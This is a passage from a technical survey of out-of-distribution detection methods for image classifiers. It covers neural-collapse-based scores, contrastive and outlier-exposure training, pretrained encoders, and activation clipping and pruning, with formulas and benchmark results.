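ViM needs no theory about where the principal subspace comes from. Later detectors start from one. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. It has four parts:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
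3. The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The classifier increasingly picks the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement in the second part is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For three classes, the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes. The $K$ means span only $K-1$ dimensions, so a fully collapsed ten-class network would place all its training features at ten points in a nine-dimensional subspace.

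Full collapse requires prolonged training, and most networks in use are not trained that long. However, Kim and Yoon note that the trend towards collapse appears well before that point on many architectures and tasks.

### NECO: the share of a vector inside the subspace

The properties of neural collapse describe training data and do not by themselves imply anything about OOD inputs. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a fifth property, in which the mean feature vector of the OOD data becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training proceeds. They tracked these angles while training two networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as OOD data, and found that the angles moved towards 90 degrees.

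Their score is the share of a vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

where $P$ projects the feature vector $f(x)$ onto the top principal components. A higher score means a more familiar input. For the two images in the ViM example, the part inside the plane has length 5 in both cases, and the scores are 5/5.22, or 0.96, and 5/5.59, or 0.89. Doubling a feature vector would double its residual but leave this ratio unchanged.

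For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues also multiply the ratio by the largest logit, which adds class information. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the product had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 33.1% for the largest logit alone and 29.5% for ViM. On SwinV2, another transformer, the product had an average FPR95 of 59.2%, compared with 67.2% for the largest logit alone.

The theoretical support is weaker than these results. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the *mean* OOD vector scores 0 if the collapse properties and the fifth property hold, and they acknowledge that this doesn't extend to individual inputs. Suppose the first two axes span the principal subspace, and half of the OOD inputs have centred features (3, 0, 1) while the other half have (−3, 0, 1). Their mean, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to the subspace and scores 0, but each input scores 0.95.

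*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves a related result for fully collapsed networks whose final layer has no constants. A group of images from one unfamiliar class is perpendicular to the training subspace if and only if the network's average output over the group is uniform across the known classes. A driving network that consistently labels scooters as cars, the kind of error a safety monitor most needs to catch, violates this condition, so scooter features must lie partly inside the subspace.

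### Closeness to the class weights

NECO treats all directions inside the principal subspace alike. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the third part of neural collapse to check the direction of the predicted class in particular. If features shrink to their class means and those means line up with the weights, then an ID feature vector, measured from the overall training mean $\mu$, should point along the weight vector $w_c$ of its predicted class. Their proximity score is

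$$\mathrm{pScore}(x) = \frac{w_c \cdot (f(x) - \mu)}{\lVert f(x) - \mu \rVert}$$

This score equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors multiplied by the length of $w_c$. A fixed threshold accepts a cone around each weight vector, with wider cones for classes with longer weight vectors. The full detector, NCI, adds a small multiple of the feature vector's L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values). Liu and Qin chose the multiplier using images of random noise, so they needed no samples from the test datasets.

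The alignment appears early. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), NCI separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for maximum softmax probability. Liu and Qin then compared detectors on two finished networks, neither of which had fully collapsed. Average AUROC was:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.816 |
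| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.826 |
| ViM | 0.919 | 0.844 |
| NECO | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| Proximity score only | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| NCI (proximity and length) | 0.905 | 0.886 |

NCI's main strength is consistency. Nearest neighbours and ViM beat it on CIFAR-10, and methods that rescale activations matched or beat it on ImageNet, but the rescaling methods did much worse on CIFAR-10. NCI also needs little compute, because it uses only one weight vector and the training mean. On ImageNet it took 6.84 milliseconds per image, about the same as a softmax score, while ViM and NECO took 9.55.

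Peng and colleagues measured a much lower average AUROC for NECO on an ImageNet ResNet-50, 0.750. The OOD datasets differed, but so did the results on shared datasets. On iNaturalist, NECO scored 0.694 in their test and 0.924 in Liu and Qin's, while on textures it scored 0.957 and 0.892, respectively. ViM's residual, when used alone, is also strong on textures and weak on iNaturalist. Peng and colleagues may therefore have computed NECO without the largest logit, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes as an optional factor.

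### Why unfamiliar inputs often have shorter feature vectors

NCI needed feature length to perform well on ImageNet, and many researchers have observed that OOD inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. Park, Chai and colleagues explain this in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by treating length as a form of classifier confidence.

If we replace each of the predicted class's weights on a ReLU layer with +1 or −1, according to its sign, the logit becomes the total activation of the neurons with positive weights minus that of the neurons with negative weights. Training tends to activate the first group and push the second towards zero. For a well-learned image, the second group's activations are zero, so the logit equals the sum of all the activations, which is the L1 norm. With signs (+, +, −, −), a car image with activations (3, 2, 0, 0) has a logit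 and a norm of 5, while an unfamiliar image with activations (1, 1, 1, 0) has a logit of 1 and a norm of 3.

The explanation is less secure for OOD inputs, because training doesn't make their activations match the signs. An input with activations (3, 3, 3, 3) would have a logit of 0 for this class but a norm of 12. Liu and Qin instead attribute the difference in length to the symmetric arrangement of class means, which forces ID features away from the origin, while nothing in training pushes OOD features outward.

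Park and colleagues tested the effect of labels by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with altered labels. When every image had the same label, feature vector length did not separate the training images from OOD images. With random labels it did, but the separation did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images. Apparently, the network has to distinguish between classes for length to separate training images from OOD images, and the images within a class must have something in common for this to work on new images.

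Feature length can also fail when the labels are correct. The L1 norm alone had an average AUROC of 0.924 on a CIFAR-10 network but 0.580 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to give images of the same class similar features. Park and colleagues attribute this to inactive neurons, which the norm doesn't take into account. If a familiar image activates 100 neurons at 2 each and an unfamiliar one activates 200 at 1 each, both norms are 200. Dividing by the number of active neurons gives 2 and 1, and this correction raised AUROC on the ImageNet network to 0.923. The corrected score was still weak on textures, with an FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 11.6% for the distance-based detector SSD. A score that behaves like classifier confidence can be high for inputs far from the training data.

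The usefulness of length also depends on how a score uses it. If the shifted feature vector is zero, ViM's virtual logit and real logits are all 0. With 1,000 classes, the ViM score is then 1/1,001, which rates the input as far more familiar than a typical training image, whose virtual logit is about as high as its largest real logit. An image that barely activates the layer can have a shifted feature vector close to zero. The length term in NCI would make such an image look more out-of-distribution.

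### Separating features by their effect on the output

ActSub, a method by Zöngür and colleagues, ranks directions in feature space by how much they affect the logits, whereas principal components rank them by how much the training features vary along them. It applies a singular value decomposition to the final layer's weight matrix, which yields perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Zöngür and colleagues call the first directions "decisive" and the rest "insignificant". The insignificant group includes every direction that leaves the logits unchanged, at least 1,048 of them in a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. ActSub sets the boundary between the groups so that the decisive and insignificant parts of a training feature vector are, on average, equally long.

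For far-OOD inputs, ActSub uses the insignificant part. It measures the angle between this part of the new input and the same part of training images, and averages the cosine over the closest matches in a random 10% of the training set. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training pulls even unfamiliar inputs towards the known classes in the decisive directions but leaves the others largely alone. Their AUROC results for this similarity score support the argument for far-OOD inputs only:

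| Features compared | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole vector | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant part | 0.675 | 0.927 |

For near-OOD inputs, ActSub uses the decisive part. It removes the insignificant part and then applies SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy score. Without this removal, SCALE can treat two inputs with identical logits differently. The final detector multiplies the two scores, with an exponent that sets their balance. Compared with SCALE alone on the ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered average FPR95 from 59.8% to 52.6% on near-OOD data and from 16.5% to 14.3% on far-OOD data.

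The insignificant directions are less reliable on other networks. On MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, their score alone had an average AUROC of 0.762, while the score from the decisive part averaged 0.950 and the combination 0.954. ActSub also requires stored training features, as well as validation data to choose the exponent.

### How far real networks fit the theory

In a fully collapsed network, the directions in which features vary would be the same ones that determine the class. ResNet-50 is far from this state. When Zöngür and colleagues chose the insignificant directions by low variance instead of low effect on the logits, far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.716. They also found that the direction that raises all logits equally, and so never changes a probability, overlapped most with the first principal component, which is the direction of highest variance.

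Incomplete collapse can help detection because the remaining variation within a class carries information. CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes the part of a feature vector that lies along the predicted class's weight vector and compares the direction of the remainder with the average for that class. It then puts the result and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. Across five combinations of network and training set, CORE had a mean AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.816 for ViM. The remainder still affects the logits of the other classes, so Yang and colleagues go too far in describing it as what the classifier discards.

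Evidence is mixed on whether more collapse improves OOD detection. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite earlier work in which collapsed networks detected OOD inputs better, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing tighter clusters made detection worse. *BootOOD* (2025) separates inputs by feature length instead of relying on perpendicular OOD features, which it calls a strong assumption.

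That assumption fails most clearly on near-OOD inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs. Residual length alone had an AUROC of 0.460, slightly worse than guessing, so the CIFAR-10 images tended to fit the principal subspace at least as well as the CIFAR-100 images. ViM reached 0.676 and NECO 0.703, both below the 0.754 of maximum softmax probability. In a separate test on this pair of datasets, CORE also did worse than the energy score, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.792.

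Far-OOD inputs can instead be hard to detect because the high-variance directions that dominate nearest-neighbour distances can hide a small residual. Peng and colleagues compute these distances separately inside and outside the subspace and rescale each by its spread on training data. On their CIFAR-100 network, this lowered average FPR95 from 36.8% with ordinary nearest neighbours to 26.7%. On handwritten digits, it fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. They also prove that detection becomes perfect as the training residuals shrink to a point, but the proof assumes that the gap between ID and OOD distances stays above a fixed minimum.

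*Beyond the Class Subspace* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If every training image comes from the same kind of scene or sensor, the features that distinguish this setting from others don't help separate the classes, so training tends to suppress them for both ID and OOD inputs. Rescaling can enlarge a small difference only if the network hasn't removed it. The paper's tests rarely found that the signal had vanished. On the six strongly collapsed datasets, OOD inputs had more energy outside the main subspace on average than ID inputs in 28 of 30 train-test splits. Even so, standard detectors on such networks could have an FPR95 above 50% for images from entirely different domains.

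## Training networks so that unfamiliar inputs stand apart

Post-hoc detectors can only use information that the trained network keeps in its features. If a network gives a scooter and a car the same feature vector, no distance, angle or residual computed from that vector can separate them. Several methods therefore change the training. Some make the network keep more detail, and others teach it to map unfamiliar images to a separate part of feature space.

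### What a classifier has no reason to learn

A network trained to tell cars from trucks might be able to do so almost entirely from a vehicle's height relative to its length. The training loss doesn't require it to represent wheels or windows, because both classes have them, so it could represent a dog with truck-like proportions much as it represents a truck.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on the car and truck images in CIFAR-10. It labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. They also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

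Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on ID classes is unsuited to detecting OOD inputs. But two or three classes are an extreme case. A network with a thousand classes has to learn many more distinctions, some of which will also separate new objects from known ones.

The loss of information can be worse when all the training images come from one setting, or domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the class holds no information about the domain. The proof assumes that the domain never varies in training and is independent of the features that determine the class.

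Real networks don't compress this far. With maximum softmax probability as the score, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on images of colon tissue had an average FPR95 of 53.0% on images from other domains, such as street numbers and handwritten digits. Using the Mahalanobis distance on the same network lowered the FPR95 to 12.5%, so the features still held much of the information that the softmax score didn't capture.

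### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise individual images rather than classes, so it needs no labels. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and make two altered views of each, by random cropping, flipping and colour changes.
2. Run every view through the network and a small extra module, and scale each output vector to length 1.
3. Adjust the weights to pull the two views of each image together and push views of different images apart.

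For a view $i$ whose partner is view $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u_j / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i \cdot u_k / \tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the scaled output vector of view $i$, the sum covers all other views in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The product $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and a view has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and cosines of 0.1 and −0.2 with two views of other images. Dividing each cosine by the temperature and exponentiating gives 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the loss is −log(6.05/7.94), or 0.27. If the network barely distinguished the first two images, so that their cosine was 0.8 instead of 0.1, the loss would be 0.66.

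When a batch contains many cars, recognizing that an image shows a car does little to lower this loss, so the network has to represent what makes one car different from another. Some of that detail may also distinguish a scooter from a car. However, the network also learns to ignore whatever the random alterations change, so after training with strong colour changes, it might miss an object that is unusual only in its colour.

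Supervised contrastive learning also uses class labels, and pulls together the features of all views of images from the same class. This makes the classes easier to separate but brings back part of the original problem, because the training objective again does less to preserve details that vary within a class.

### SSD and CSI

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) combines label-free contrastive training with the Mahalanobis distance. Because it has no labels to define classes, the method fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the normalised features of the whole training set. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.553 for the same kind of score on an ordinary classifier.

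SSD beat the supervised features on more than half of the dataset pairs tested, but its AUROC was only 0.452, worse than guessing, on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The supervised features reached 0.755 on the same images.

Adding labels to the contrastive loss raised the CIFAR-100 result to 0.721, and replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the softmax score of a small classifier trained on those features raised it to 0.783. That is only 0.003 above the result Sehwag and colleagues list for the softmax score of an ordinary classifier. The label-free version has a more practical advantage because it can learn from unlabelled images. In one test, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to a training set of 5,000 raised AUROC from 0.947 to 0.994.

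In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) rotated each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained the network to push the rotated copies' features away from the original's, as if they were different images. A rotated photo contains the same objects but rarely occurs in the training data, so it serves as an artificial OOD example. They also trained an additional classifier to predict the rotation.

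CSI's basic score is the highest cosine similarity between the new input and any training image, multiplied by the length of the input's vector. The full score sums this over all four rotations of the input and adds the rotation classifier's logits for the correct rotations.

In tests that used one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, plain contrastive learning had a mean AUROC of 0.879, and CSI raised it to 0.943. When Tack and colleagues instead treated rotated copies as views of the same image, the mean AUROC was 0.765.

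The right alteration depends on the data. Photographs of textures look much the same at any angle. For these, detection was worse after training with rotation than after plain contrastive learning, but better after training with added noise. Rotation may also be a poor choice for tissue slides and satellite photos, which have no natural upright position.

### CIDER: compact classes, far apart

Contrastive methods place normalised features on a sphere, but the usual losses don't directly control how far apart the classes are. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced CIDER to do so. It gives each class a prototype $\mu_c$, a direction on the sphere that training updates as a running average of the class's normalised vectors. A compactness loss pulls each image towards the prototype of its class:

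$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{c(i)} / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the normalised vector of image $i$, $c(i)$ is its class, $N$ is the number of images and $C$ the number of classes. A dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \left( \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\mu_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau} \right)$$

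CIDER minimises the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss. The dispersion loss spreads the class prototypes apart, on the reasoning that unfamiliar images tend to fall between known classes, as a fox might fall between cats and dogs. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. If the prototypes move to 90 degrees apart and the fox stays halfway, it is 45 degrees from each.

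Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this picture. The last column shows how much farther OOD images were from the nearest prototype than ID images were, averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Training | Between prototypes | Image to own prototype | Extra distance of OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

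CIDER's 87.5 degrees is fairly close to the limit of about 96 for ten classes.

On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, CIDER with nearest-neighbour scoring had an average FPR95 of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for supervised contrastive training with the same score and 83.1% for maximum softmax probability on an ordinary classifier. The dispersion loss helped less than one would expect from the geometry. Adding it to the compactness loss raised average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.877, but most of the gain came from one dataset of scenes, and AUROC on pictures of places fell from 0.796 to 0.734.

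### Outlier exposure

SSD, CSI and CIDER train only on ID images and altered copies of them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed also training the network on real outliers from an auxiliary dataset, such as a large collection of random photos, in the hope that this helps the network detect other kinds of OOD input too.

The network learns to classify ID images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for auxiliary ones. A common version adds this loss for each auxiliary image:

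$$L_{\text{OE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(x)$$

With three classes, the loss is lowest, at 1.10, when every class gets a probability of one third. The earlier confident output for "car", with logits of 6, 2 and 1, has a loss of about 3.0.

### Pushing outliers into unused directions

Outlier exposure acts on the outputs. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a loss that acts on the features. Because neural collapse confines ID features to the few dimensions spanned by the class weight vectors, the separation loss pushes auxiliary images into the remaining dimensions:

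$$L_{\text{Sep}}(x) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| \hat{f}(x) \cdot \hat{w}_i \right|$$

where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the normalised feature vector and $\hat{w}_i$ is the normalised weight vector of class $i$. The loss is zero when the features are perpendicular to every weight vector. A clustering loss, $-\hat{f}(x) \cdot \hat{w}_y$, pulls each ID image towards the weight vector of its own class $y$. The full training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus the clustering loss, the separation loss and half the outlier exposure loss.

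The score for a new input is its maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine used in the separation loss. The cosine term matters little when there are many classes. In a fully collapsed network with $C$ classes, it is about $2/C$ for an ID image, or 0.02 with 100 classes. Dropping it raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 29.5% to 30.0%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the training.

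Wu and colleagues used 300,000 random images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers for the CIFAR networks, and part of ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, for the ImageNet networks. Average FPR95 on the test datasets was:

| ID dataset and network | Outlier exposure | With feature separation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 37.8% | 29.5% |
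| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Auxiliary images made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 53.4% for maximum softmax probability on an ordinary WideResNet and 21.4% for CIDER. The ImageNet results are much weaker. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 54.7% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 without auxiliary images, although the two papers used different setups.

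The explanation for the improvement is also incomplete. Outlier exposure alone seems to move most of the OOD features out of the subspace occupied by ID features, although Wu and colleagues argue that it leaves them in nearly the same subspace. They measured the reconstruction error of unseen OOD features, which is how much of them lies outside the span of the weight vectors. It was 0.32 in the ordinary network, 0.83 after outlier exposure and 0.86 with the new losses. The new losses had a clearer effect on the average cosine between OOD features and the weight vector of the predicted class, which fell from 0.32 to almost zero.

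The method needs more features than classes. With 64 features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it improved FPR95 over outlier exposure by only about two percentage points.

### Outliers unlike those used in training

Most of these tests use ordinary photographs both as auxiliary outliers and as OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD dataset, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 25.1% and feature separation 24.6%, compared with 55.8% for CIDER. But the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection, so the auxiliary images closely resembled the test images in style and resolution.

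Training with outliers helps less when they bear less resemblance to the unfamiliar inputs the network later sees. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure on a set of varied photos. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. They also trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "OOD" class containing images of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

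The same limitation appears in factory inspection, where *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative as outliers for detecting manufacturing defects. A scratched screw looks far more like an intact screw than like a random photo, so a network can learn to reject the photos without learning anything about scratches. Similarly, training a driving network with random web photos as outliers might help it reject an image from the wrong camera but do little to help it detect an unusual vehicle on an ordinary road.

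### Features from large pretrained encoders

Engineers can also use features from a network already trained on a much broader collection of images. DINOv2 learned from a very large image collection without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Neither learned only to tell a small set of classes apart, so their features can keep information that those classes don't need.

Yang, Kar and colleagues compared frozen DINOv2 features with networks trained further on single-domain datasets, including butterflies, food, satellite photos and tissue slides. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as new classes from the same domain. With nearest-neighbour scoring, FPR95 averaged over ten datasets was:

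| Features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 61.5% | 32.9% |

Frozen DINOv2 almost always recognised images from another domain as unfamiliar, but missed four out of five new classes within the domain. Fine-tuning improved detection of the new classes but lost much of the advantage on other domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also found this loss when DINOv2 was fine-tuned on one domain. As training went on, the features effectively used fewer directions, and detection generally got worse, as measured by FPR95.

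Yang, Kar and colleagues use both sets of features. They first reject any image that is too far from the training images in frozen DINOv2 space, then apply a detector to the fine-tuned network's features. With fine-tuned DINOv2 and nearest neighbours as the second stage, FPR95 was 3.2% on other domains and 65.2% on new classes. The first stage nearly solves the easier problem of detecting other domains, but leaves detection of new classes slightly worse than before.

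Larger encoders help detect new classes in broad datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, Li and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 80.4% for a ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the largest DINOv2 model, using the largest logit as the score. To estimate how much better a detector could do, they also trained a linear classifier on features of both ID and OOD images, which would not be possible for a deployed system. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

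### When the pretraining data may contain the test classes

When an encoder is trained on a huge collection of web images, its training data may already include scooters, X-rays and most other things that researchers use as OOD inputs. It's then unclear what "unfamiliar" means, and whether a good result shows that the method can detect new kinds of input or that the encoder recognizes kinds it was trained on.

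Pretraining on data that includes the test classes appears to affect detection results. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their ImageNet accuracy was close to that of other strong networks. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had trained on the test classes, and probably on many of the test images.

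Yang, Kar and colleagues answer the objection with a test on two kinds of medical image that they consider new to DINOv2. With colon tissue as ID and chest X-rays as OOD, frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 0.1%. This is weak evidence because the task is easy. Maximum softmax probability on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of only 3.3% on the same X-rays. The researchers also do not show that DINOv2's training data contained no X-rays.

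The definition of "out-of-distribution" can still hold if "in-distribution" refers to the data for the task rather than to everything the encoder has seen. A driving classifier with no scooter class will mislabel a scooter whether or not its encoder saw thousands of them in pretraining, so the detector should flag it. Earlier exposure may make scooters easier to flag, so a benchmark full of common objects can overstate how well the detector would handle an object that was also missing from the pretraining data, such as a new type of vehicle.

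### The costs of retraining

Retraining can take a long time, and it produces a new network that engineers have to test again. SSD and CIDER used 500 epochs of training on the CIFAR datasets, while Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary WideResNet for 200. Fine-tuning with auxiliary images takes fewer epochs, with 50 on CIFAR and 5 on ImageNet.

Training a network this way doesn't have to lower its classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the version of CSI that uses labels raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.8%. Averaging the network's predictions over four rotations raised it to 96.1% but made the network four times slower. Ming and colleagues report that CIDER improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.76 percentage points. With feature separation, the ImageNet ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate, about the same as with outlier exposure alone.

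Losses in classification quality were larger on other data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) tested several of these methods on sensor recordings and other time series. Supervised contrastive training lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 79.0 to 67.5, while CIDER kept it at 78.9. The best detection score on the contrastive features reached an AUROC of only 0.938 on near-OOD data, compared with 0.919 for the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network.

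In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, including added fog, snow and blur. This drawback matters particularly for vehicles. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images can also lower its confidence on a familiar car in bad weather, which it should still classify correctly.

Using a frozen encoder as a first-stage filter avoids retraining the classifier, but it requires running a second network on every image and adds false alarms. Yang, Kar and colleagues set the filter's threshold to accept 99% of training images, so it should wrongly reject about 1% of ordinary inputs. At ten frames per second, that is one extra false alarm every ten seconds on average. Accepting more training images reduces these alarms but makes the threshold more sensitive to odd training photos. In a dataset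 of rocks that included a photo of a marble countertop, the 99% threshold was so loose that FPR95 on other domains was 52.5%. Accepting 98% of training images instead cut this to 27.9%.

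## Trimming and rescaling activations before scoring

Engineers can also improve detection without retraining by changing the feature vector just before the final layer. Some methods clip large activations, some remove weak ones, and others rescale all activations. Most then compute the energy score from the new logits. The original final layer can still classify the input from the unmodified features, so these changes don't have to reduce accuracy.

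### Clipping large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) measured the average activation of each neuron in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The averages were nearly the same for every neuron on ImageNet images but varied widely on nature photographs from iNaturalist, where some neurons had much higher averages than the rest. A few very large activations can produce a high logit for a class the image doesn't resemble.

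ReAct limits every activation to a maximum $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

The limit is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which was 1.00 for the ResNet-50. They chose it by testing seven percentiles on images of random noise, so they needed no samples from the OOD test datasets.

Suppose a class has three neurons, each with a weight of 1. An OOD input with activations (1, 1, 10) gets a logit of 12, and an ID input with activations (2, 2, 2) gets 6, so the OOD input looks more familiar. Clipping at 2 reduces the OOD logit to 4 and leaves the ID logit at 6. Clipping at 1 would turn both inputs into (1, 1, 1), and the detector could no longer separate them. Results on the ResNet-50, averaged over four OOD datasets, show the same trade-off:

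| Percentile | Limit | FPR95 | Accuracy with clipped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | None | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Clipping helped much less on smaller datasets. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered FPR95 only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

The example works because all the weights are positive. If the third weight were −1, the OOD logit would be −8, and clipping would raise it to 0. Sun and colleagues prove that clipping lowers OOD activations more than ID ones on average if OOD activations are more variable and more skewed towards high values. To extend this result to the logits, they also assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. Adding a constant to all the weights can make these sums positive, but it also changes the energy score.

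They attribute the peaks to batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using a mean and variance estimated from the training data. When they recomputed these statistics from a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared. This can't be the full explanation, because clipping also lowered FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% in a network with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image.

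### Keeping the strongest contributions

A neuron's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by its weight. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, found that only some neurons contribute much to a class's logit on ID images, while OOD images produce noisy contributions from many others. DICE removes the weights that usually contribute least:

1. For each neuron and class, multiply the weight by the neuron's average activation over the training images.
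2. Rank these average contributions across all neurons and classes.
3. Keep the weights with the largest contributions and set the rest to zero. On ImageNet, DICE removes 70% of the weights.
4. Compute a new input's logits with the remaining weights, and take the energy score.

Suppose the weights for "car" are 2, 1 and −1, and the neurons' average activations are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The average contributions are then 2, 0.5 and −0.2. If DICE keeps only the first weight, the "car" logit drops from 7 to 1 for an OOD input with activations (0.5, 6, 0), but only from 5 to 4 for an ID input with activations (2, 1, 0).

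Sun and Li explain the benefit through variance. If contributions are independent, their variances add up, so removing some makes the logit vary less. This happens for both ID and OOD inputs, and it would not help if the average ID and OOD logits also moved closer together. On a CIFAR-100 network, however, the average gap between the largest ID and OOD logits grew from 6.67 with all the weights to 7.28 after removing 70% of them.

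On the ImageNet ResNet-50, DICE lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 34.8%. Removing the same share of weights at random raised it to 76.3%, and removing those closest to zero lowered it only to 52.8%, because this leaves large negative weights, which can add a lot of noise. Combining DICE with ReAct lowered it to 27.3%, better than either alone, so the two seem to remove partly different errors.

LINe, a 2023 method, keeps the neurons that are important to each class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2024) describes LINe as reducing noise from neurons by calculating Shapley values. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that neuron, over every order in which the neurons could be added. For a logit that is a plain weighted sum, this is the weight times the activation, which is the quantity DICE averages.

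### Pruning most activations

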